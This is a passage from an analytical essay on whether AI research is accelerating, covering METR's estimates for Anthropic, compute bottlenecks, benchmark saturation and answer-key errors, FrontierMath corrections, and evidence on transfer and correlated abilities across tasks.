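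|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 372 |

With r at 2, ideas still get harder to find, but the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Taken literally, the formula puts efficiency at infinity after 41 months, so at least one of its assumptions must fail before then. With r at 0.5, the difficulty grows faster and the percentage growth rate of A dwindles, but A keeps rising by the same absolute amount every year, without end. The pessimistic version of the standard model therefore produces a severe slowdown but no ceiling.

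Cunningham and colleagues explain how r could drop during an acceleration. If the low-level programs that run on the chips already use 50 per cent of the hardware's capacity, engineers can at most double their efficiency. And if training consists of two necessary processes that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, however much that process improves. These are true ceilings, but only on components, and they would make the acceleration temporary.

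Nobody knows r for AI research precisely. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for pretraining small models, to 10-fold, for all of a developer's methods together. They put growth in the total stock of AI chips at about 3.3-fold a year. If we used chips as the measure of all research effort, r would be between about 0.3 and 1.9, a range that extends both below and above the threshold.

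In the speedrun, the estimate of r depends heavily on whether earlier research is counted as effort. After the 19th record, cumulative spending on labour rose from about $50,000 to $250,000, or 2.3 doublings, while speed rose by 1.2 doublings, which makes r about 0.5. If the ideas that early contributors imported had cost $1 million to develop, and that sum were included, cumulative effort would have risen only from $1.05 million to $1.25 million, a quarter of a doubling, and r would be nearly 5.

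### AI as a source of research effort

The table assumes that AI does all the research. People still do part of it, so the strength of the loop also depends on how much a better model adds to a laboratory's research. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity at AI companies by at least 15 per cent. Productivity here means what the same staff get done with AI's help. They roughly estimated the gain since the launch of coding agents at 9 per cent per point, which is below that threshold, but saw ample evidence that it had been increasing. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists listed reasons an acceleration might fade, such as shortages of data, chips or experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these and could not rule out "an extended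 and rapid acceleration".

The best evidence since then comes from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

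The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included all developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4, either because earlier measurements had understated Anthropic's models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

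Outsiders cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, and that much of the evidence was open to more than one interpretation. The direction of the estimate is credible because METR took no payment and was free to disclose that there were redactions, but the size of the effect and the share due to AI rest largely on METR's judgement.

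In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the estimate is roughly right, AI must be far more than doubling research labour. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Capability depends on both training computing and algorithms, and the growth of computing has not sped up. If each contributed half of the earlier growth in capability, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so progress that is two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

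Cotra then adds the effect that Bloom and colleagues measured. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. This raises her guess to about ten times the labour, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff report informally. Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts instead from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In each of the economic models he tried, this implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

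METR found much less on the speedrun when it gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to beat a record from March 2026. Two of them pursued apparent gains that were random noise. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved on the record by about 1.5 and 1 per cent, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Newer models have since replaced both. The agents also worked alone in the test, whereas Anthropic's researchers direct theirs. METR notes that people and agents together might do considerably better than either alone.

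In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, examines the Anthropic findings by dividing the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of progress on the index had brought a surprisingly large amount of extra labour. He raised his estimate of the third link a little and of the second only slightly, and he concludes that the evidence for self-sustaining acceleration "doesn't feel overwhelming at all".

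### Experiments that wait for chips

Davidson has doubts about the second link because computing is scarce. An idea for improving a model is worth little until someone has tested it, and testing requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products and 90 per cent for experiments. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing to test, a laboratory with ten times as many researchers and the same chips would have more ideas waiting to be tested but could not test them any faster.

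How far labour can replace experiments is an empirical question without a good answer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a model in which labour and computing can partly replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

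The speedrun doesn't settle the question either. A contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", but a full run takes under two minutes. With the largest models, researchers may have to spend millions of dollars to learn whether a change to pretraining works.

Anthropic's recent record is more informative. Its progress roughly doubled while the growth of its training computing did not speed up, which, as Davidson points out, counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing accelerates with it. He finds a moderate view more plausible, on which computing caps the speedup at several times today's pace, and nothing at Anthropic has tested that yet. METR saw no bottleneck likely to bite within twelve months. But as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various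 bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI improves AI.)

A cap of this kind would limit how fast research moves, but research capped at three times its former pace would still be faster than before.

### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Another objection concerns how researchers measure r. Some innovations help large models far more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. It might save 10 per cent in a training run of 10^20 operations and make training four times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

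*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that in experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, new methods brought larger gains as models used more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite related work that estimates algorithmic progress in pretraining at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

So some of the apparent progress in software may be a by-product of bigger budgets. If developers invent a method and then train with a thousand times more computing power, the gain is attributed to the method, even though the method would not have produced it at the old scale. An estimate of r from those years would be too high for a future in which AI does the research but the supply of chips barely grows.

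Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each year's methods with those of the year before, when budgets were not much smaller. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the older methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods gave a 3.3-fold gain. If the company had used the new methods on the old budget, the gain would have been 2.5-fold.

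How much that difference matters depends on the starting value of r. Because growth compounds, the two gains should be compared by their logarithms, and the second gain's logarithm is about a quarter lower than the first's. The same correction would lower an r of 2 to about 1.5, at which progress would still accelerate, but it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, at which progress would slow down. Davidson's figures are only illustrations, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

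### If effort stopped growing

Every case of steady progress so far, from chips to language models, relied on ever-increasing effort. Suppose that research effort has doubled every year and that r is 1, so efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort does. Then budgets freeze, and AI contributes nothing to the research. Laboratories keep spending at their peak rate, but cumulative effort now takes about 17 months to double instead of 12, then nearly three years, then nearly six. Efficiency doubles on the same slowing schedule. Researchers would see progress slow abruptly, even though they were working as hard as ever and the difficulty of finding ideas still followed the same formula.

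If computing power stopped growing, progress would slow further, because some gains appear only at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues consider a slowdown in computing growth possible, since electricity, capital or the wider economy may limit it, and they observe that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued scaling. AI could counteract the slowdown by supplying the missing research effort, as it seems to have begun to do at Anthropic, and revenue from better models could pay for more chips. Individual companies already use their growing revenue to pay for larger clusters. If customers stopped paying more for better models, this source of funding would weaken, and progress could slow even if research productivity stayed the same.

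## Benchmark saturation: limits of the test and limits of the system

Under Premise 3, a test score measures ability, so if the score stops rising, ability has stopped growing. A flat percentage score alone can't show this, because a system can keep improving after it has answered every question on a test correctly.

### Why percentage scores trace an S-curve

A hypothetical test has 100 questions, each with a difficulty level from 1 to 9. Many questions are of middling difficulty, and few are very easy or very hard. A system at ability level 3 correctly answers every question up to difficulty 3 and none above it. The system's ability rises by exactly one level a year.

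| Year and ability level | Questions at that level | Score | Score if a tenth of the answer key is wrong | Score on a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 35 | 31.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 65 | 58.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 20 | 85 | 76.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 95 | 85.5 | 15 |
| 8 | 4 | 99 | 89.1 | 35 |
| 9 | 1 | 100 | 90 | 65 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 85 |

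The score rises by 30 points in year 5 and by 1 point in year 9, although the system improves by the same amount each year. The gains shrink entirely because of the difficulty levels the test's makers chose for their questions. In year 9 the same system gains 30 points on the harder test, whose questions run from level 5 to level 13.

If a tenth of the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 90. Someone who did not know about the errors would think the system had permanently stalled with ten questions unsolved.

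Benchmark scores sometimes flatten at the top of a test, where there is no room left to show improvement. Some stall well below the top. If a stalled score starts rising again, whatever held it back was temporary. Only a lasting stall well below the top could be evidence of a limit on the system, and only if the unsolved questions are sound.

### Tests that no longer separate the best models

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) cites GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a prime example. In the results published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model available by September 2026, six leading models score between 92.6 and 96.0 per cent on GPQA's Diamond subset. Five of the six range from 21.4 to 64.6 per cent on a newer test, Terminal-Bench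 Science, which shows that models with similar GPQA scores still differ widely in their ability at science.

In 2022, Ott and colleagues described patterns of saturation but set no numerical criterion for it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposed one and applied it to 60 text-based tests. For each test, the paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best model by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio, R. The saturation index is e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. The paper classed 29 of the 60 tests as highly or very highly saturated. The share was 43 per cent among tests less than two years old and 55 per cent among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no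 clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests had private questions.

The count of 29 depends on how the researchers estimated noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a 400-question test counts as 20. If the best system on such a test scores 96 per cent and the fifth-best scores 92, the index is 0.75, which they class as high. Counting all 400 questions lowers it to 0.003. In the study, counting every question moved more than four-fifths of the tests into a different category, usually a neighbouring one, but left their ranking much the same.

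The index also does not measure how close the scores are to the top. If the best and fifth-best systems scored 52 and 48 per cent, the index would be 0.94, higher than for the systems with scores in the nineties. Akhtar and colleagues call such bunching below the top "stagnation". It might come from a limit of the models, from noise or from flaws in the test, and they say that a new training method may end it. Their figure of 29 is therefore not a count of mastered tasks or of limits. They listed ARC-AGI, the grid-puzzle test, among those that had stayed unsaturated. By September, five leading models were scoring 97.5 or 98.5 per cent on its original version.

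### Stalls below the top

Scores on SWE-bench Verified appeared to stall well below 100 per cent. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, a model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which hidden automated tests then check. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026.

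OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. The hidden tests for one problem required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so the tests rejected working fixes that used any other name.

That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A system that repaired every fault correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements would have scored about 84 per cent, only about three points above the best actual score. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5 and 10 per cent of the problems were flawed, which would have made the stall look much more like a limit of the models.

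Flawed questions can also raise scores. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation partly to better models and partly to test questions that probably ended up in the training data. OpenAI found signs of such leaks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. Anthropic's evidence is more reassuring. A summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 6*, reports that the model's SWE-bench results held up after aggressive filtering for memorised answers.

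OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent on it in eight months, but estimates that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken. Models can score above the roughly 70 per cent of tasks that are sound because some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. A benchmark's error rate therefore gives only a rough idea of the highest score achievable in practice.

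The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show a possible stall that is still unexplained. On DeepSWE, another coding test, six leading models score between 67.4 and 74.1 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra gained only 1.4 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, also a coding test, the score rose from 37.3 to 57.9 per cent between the same two models. Two months is too short to establish a lasting stall, and after the two SWE-bench audits, DeepSWE itself should be the first thing to check.

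EBR-bench is a better candidate for a limit of the system, because a faulty answer key is unlikely to explain its result. In this test, a model repeatedly plays a long strategic board game. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models play tolerably from the start but have so far improved little or not at all with practice. Sutskever thinks current methods lack this ability to learn from experience.

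A low benchmark score can rise quickly. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system finds its way around unfamiliar environments. Two models from July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored 7.8 and 30.2 per cent on it respectively. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 per cent. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with two changed settings, which it says were not aimed at this test.

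### FrontierMath from 2024 to 2026

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. At its launch in late 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that the harder problems would "resist AIs for several years", as AI World reports. Scores varied greatly with the computing and tools available to a model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini included one score of 10 per cent or less and another of at least 25 per cent, while Epoch AI's own run gave 11 per cent.

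By October 2025 the best score on FrontierMath in a single run was 29 per cent. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) examined whether more attempts would help. Epoch ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share solved was 29 per cent with one attempt, 35 with two, 39 with four, 43 with eight, 45 with sixteen and 46 with thirty-two. The gain from doubling the attempts fell from six percentage points at first to one at the end, and Epoch guessed that the share would never pass 50 per cent. It then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems the model had never solved, and every attempt failed.

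Pooling every run of every model raised the share of problems solved to 57 per cent (165 of 290). ChatGPT Agent was the only model to solve 14 of these, probably because it could search the web. Epoch estimated that all these models together would level off below 70 per cent, however often it ran them. It attributed 10 percentage points of the shortfall to possible errors in the problems and judged the other 20 out of reach.

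Models passed that level within a year. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 50 per cent, according to HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the best score by September at 94 per cent.

Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42 per cent of the original set. Checks at launch had found errors in about one problem in 20. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the models' rankings broadly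 similar.

These errors suggest another explanation for the supposed ceiling of 70 per cent. If a third of the problems were fatally flawed, only about 67 per cent were sound, and the models of October 2025 had already solved 57 per cent at least once. They may have been running out of sound problems. In that case, much of the later gain would have come from solving the same problems reliably. Epoch AI had proposed watching whether gains came from reliability or from solving problems that no model had ever solved, because it regarded the latter as a more meaningful advance in capability.

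Corrections alone cannot explain the gains on Tier 4, the hardest problems. In 2025, o4-mini led there with 6.3 per cent, or about 3 of 48 problems. Epoch AI later corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Even if o4-mini had been right on all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored under 40 per cent on the new version. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which corresponds to missing one of the 41 remaining problems.

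Epoch AI has since turned to problems that no person has solved. Its *AI in math* describes FrontierMath Erdős, which launched in September 2026 and contains 68 significant mathematical questions that were still open that August.

### How Epoch AI joins many tests into one scale

A single test covers a narrow range of ability, and a chain of overlapping tests can cover a wider one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

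score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-curve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and α controls how steeply the score rises around that point.

Suppose two tests each have a slope, α, of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 50 per cent and model B scores 73, so B is one unit above A. On the harder one, B scores 27 per cent and model C scores 73, so C is two units above B. C is therefore three units above A, although A and C were never given the same test. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and Epoch later rescaled the numbers so that GPT-5's capability is 150.

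The combined scale can still distinguish between models after individual tests saturate. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on it, 16 points above GPT-5, while the leading models' scores on GPQA barely differ. The scale also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, which was not used to build the scale. Capability on the scale accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single tests.

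But the units depend on the assumed curve. Under the formula, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 88 to 95. A curve of another shape might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The basic formula also assumes that a perfect system would score 100 per cent. If errors in the answer key limit the top score to 90 per cent, the formula never places a model more than about 2.2 units above that test's difficulty, however capable the model is. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

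Developers want tests that current models fail but the next ones might pass, and they drop tests that no longer distinguish between models. The index therefore mostly covers abilities in which somebody expected progress, and it would not show a plateau in an ability that nobody tests.

A single number also doesn't describe every model well. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on a version of the index for mathematics but 164 on one for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the software engineering version with 167, despite a lower overall score. A single scale is useful only because scores on different tests tend to rise together, and Epoch AI doesn't know why they do. There may be an underlying general ability, or companies may be working on every subject at once.

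### High scores that overstate ability

A test can also make a system look better than it is. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether the people who maintain the software would accept code that passes SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. They accepted each change or sent it back without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it.

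Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore scored the models relative to that rate, so a model with 34 per cent approval counted as reaching half the human standard. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than on the automated tests.

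Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The models had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

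METR also found that scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly under human review than under the automated tests, though this result was weak and shrank when METR left out models that had not been the best of their time. The comparison between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite. The number of tasks whose solutions passed the automated tests rose only from 60 to 63 out of 95, because most of the improvement was in code quality, which those tests do not measure. A team that watched only the benchmark would have seen diminishing returns, even though the newer model wrote code that maintainers were more willing to accept.

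## Whether a limit on one task applies to others

Premise 4 is that a limit on the tasks a team has worked on applies to all other tasks. For most of AI's history, researchers had little reason to accept it. People who wrote parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence, used different data and methods from people who wrote programs to find cars in photographs, so a stall in parsing gave little reason to expect one in finding cars.

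### A stall in object detection

In object detection, a program names the objects in a photograph and draws a box around each. The standard test around 2010 was PASCAL VOC, whose score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a program for finding the objects without raising false alarms. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that progress was slow from 2010 to 2012, with researchers making small gains by combining existing systems and slightly changing methods that already worked. On the 2010 version of the test, a popular system scored 33.4 and the leading one 40.4.

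Girshick and colleagues scored 53.7 with much help from a different task, image classification, in which a program names what a picture shows without having to locate it. Classification researchers had 1.2 million labelled images, while detection researchers had far too few to train a large neural network. The team therefore trained a network on classification first, then on the small detection set.

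The fairest comparison is with an earlier system that used the same candidate regions of each picture but hand-designed features, and scored 35.1. About 3.5 points of the improvement came from a separate step that corrected the boxes. The rest came from the borrowed data and a convolutional neural network, a type that researchers had used heavily in the 1990s. The scores do not show how much each contributed.

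At a workshop in 2012, researchers argued about how far the success in classification would carry over to detection. A detection specialist that year could have accurately reported that progress had stalled, but could not have learned from the detection scores that data collected for another task offered a remedy.

### How much one kind of data is worth in another

Transfer is improvement on one task that comes from training on another. Scores from before and after the training can show that it happened, but the size of the gain depends on the test. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured transfer in data instead. They trained some language models on Python code from scratch, and others on ordinary text first and then Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the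 same loss from scratch. They called this the effective data transferred.

In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was trained on text and then on 300,000 characters of Python. It predicted Python as well as a model trained from scratch on roughly 1,000 times as much code, so training on text helped as much as about 300 million more characters of Python would have.

When Python was scarce, a simple formula described the results:

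T = k × F^a × N^b

T is the effective data transferred, F is the number of characters of Python in the second stage, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was about 19,000, a was 0.18 and b was 0.38. For the model above, the formula gives about 140 million characters, half the value on the chart, so the formula is better for trends than for single cases. A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much transferred data. Ten times as much Python gives only 1.5 times as much, so pretraining matters less as a task's own data become plentiful.

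The team also kept the amount of Python fixed and made the models larger. The models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving, while the pretrained ones kept improving at a slower rate. A laboratory that used only this Python data would therefore have hit a plateau that larger models could not overcome. The limit was a shortage of data, which text on entirely different subjects could partly make up for.

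Pretraining on text sometimes made very small models perform worse when they had plenty of Python data to train on. It seemed to leave them too rigid to adapt well, which Hernandez and colleagues called ossification. The researchers tested only Python and measured only loss, so their constants are of little use for predicting performance on, for example, legal work.

### Later tasks that level off below 100 per cent

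Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported a less encouraging result in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021). They collected more than 4,800 experiments on image models with ten million to ten billion parameters. Other researchers had trained most of these models for their own purposes. Each model first learned to classify images from one of two collections, which held 14 million and 303 million pictures. The team then examined how well the models did on more than 20 other image tasks, usually with only a few examples of each category to learn from.

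As accuracy on the first task rose, accuracy on the later tasks rose too, but it usually flattened well below 100 per cent. The team described the pattern with a formula much like a scaling law:

later error = k × (first error)^a + e

The last term, e, is the error that would remain on the later task even if the model became perfect at the first. Performance levelled off early on some later tasks, including recognising types of tissue in bowel slides and types of land use in aerial photographs. On others, such as telling car models apart, the benefit of improving at the first task shrank gradually.

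The networks' layers may explain why. Early layers respond to simple patterns that many kinds of picture share, and later layers respond to finer details. For the tissue slides, the fifth or sixth layer gave better results than the last, because the later layers had learned details that suited the first collection but were of no use for the slides.

This is some of the best historical evidence for a ceiling that scaling does not lift, and it covers many tasks. But the level of the ceiling depended on the pair of tasks. When the team switched to the other image collection, performance on the same later task levelled off at a different level, and giving the models more examples of the later task lowered e. Ambiguous labels in the later task could not explain these changes. For many tasks e is also an extrapolation, since no model was perfect at the first task, although performance on several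 tasks did flatten completely within the observed range.

The results on tissue slides count against the hope that a better base model will improve every task, but the results on cars count against inferring a general limit from the tissue slides. Abnar and colleagues concluded that developers should invest in the diversity of their data as well as its quality and quantity. They studied only labelled images and left language for later work.

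### Newer work on language models

Researchers have since found the same irregularity in language. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task scores vary with pretraining loss. They found a clean linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers 66 tasks, reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, plateaus on others and gets worse on a few.

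Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they used a simple power law to predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, for models with up to 17 billion parameters. They used popular benchmarks and held the ratio of data to model size fixed. The two findings are compatible if task scores are predictable under a constant training recipe and much less predictable when the recipe or the task changes.

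*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes models that learn from molecules written as strings of text. Their pretraining loss kept falling as the models and data grew, but it failed to predict performance on some later tasks. In experiments from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), larger models did better on later tasks even though the pretraining loss had stopped changing. So the trend in pretraining loss, whether flat or falling, does not reliably show whether performance on a given later task will improve.

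### When many tasks share one base

A foundation model is one model trained on broad data and then used or adapted for many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term and said that transfer makes such models possible and scale makes them powerful. It also described a trend it called homogenization, in which researchers on different tasks came to use the same learning algorithms, then the same network designs, and finally the same trained model.

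Bommasani and colleagues, quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025), warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the model it is built on. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) adds that if a whole field builds on one or a few foundation models, their quirks could cause failures across the field at once.

This makes premise 4 more plausible than it was in 2012. If a base model loses track of facts in very long documents, a contract checker, a programming assistant and a historical archive tool built on it would all stop improving at about the same point. A limit found in one product would then be evidence about the other two. The failure to improve with practice on the board-game test EBR-bench may be such a limit, because most products built on the models that failed would inherit it.

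However, each of the three developers could have a purely local problem, such as inconsistent labels on the contracts or a faulty answer key for the programming test. A local stall and a shared one look much the same from inside a single project. A developer can begin to tell them apart by replacing only the base model with a newer one. If the product improves, the old base model was probably holding it back, which would mean the limit was specific to that model. If the product doesn't improve, its data, instructions and tests are the most likely causes, though the two base models might still share a weakness.

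A shared base also spreads improvements. The detection researchers had to wait until someone noticed that classification data could help and built a new system around it. Now a developer can often benefit from other people's work by switching to the newest model. An accurate report of a limit shared by many tasks may therefore go out of date for all of them at once.

### How closely abilities rise together

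If abilities are closely correlated across models, a practitioner should be able to infer more about other tasks from experience with one. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used July 2026 data from a public leaderboard to analyse 96 model configurations, each scored on the same 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as a high or low amount of reasoning. The benchmarks ranged from science questions to simulated professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the configurations identically. A single combined score accounted for 79 per cent of the total variation in scores.

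Other studies have found broadly similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews two earlier studies with mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

A correlation of 0.79 allows for many exceptions. If we treat it as an ordinary linear correlation, models' scores on one test account for about 62 per cent of the variation in their scores on another. Prediction errors would still be about 61 per cent as large as those from guessing the average every time. Such predictions are useful as a first guess about an untested ability, but they are much too imprecise to establish that the ability has a limit.

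Part of the correlation exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date could predict, the main factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with no fall or with one of more than 30 percentage points. A substantial general factor seems to remain among models of the same age.

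Even a perfect correlation between two abilities would be weak evidence that they share a ceiling. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated, but vocabulary keeps growing after height stops increasing in the late teens. To infer that two abilities will stop improving together, one needs to know that the same cause drives both and that this cause is what runs out.

There is some dispute about whether the general factor is weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used four benchmarks to calculate the factor's strength in successive periods. The factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He interprets the drop as specialisation. The first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, and he says the small samples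 make the results provisional. When he instead added models one by one to a growing sample, the share never fell below 90 per cent.

Krakauer also reports trade-offs between tasks once the general factor is removed, but the negative average correlation he found is not evidence that models give up one ability to gain another. Across five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. His general factor gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, and removing a factor like that makes the remainders of the five scores add up to roughly zero. This by itself forces an average correlation of about −0.25.

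Within the remainder, competition mathematics was grouped with graduate-level science, while school arithmetic was grouped with writing short programs. The two mathematics tests ended up in different groups, so abilities in the same subject may not improve together.

### Good at one task and poor at its neighbour

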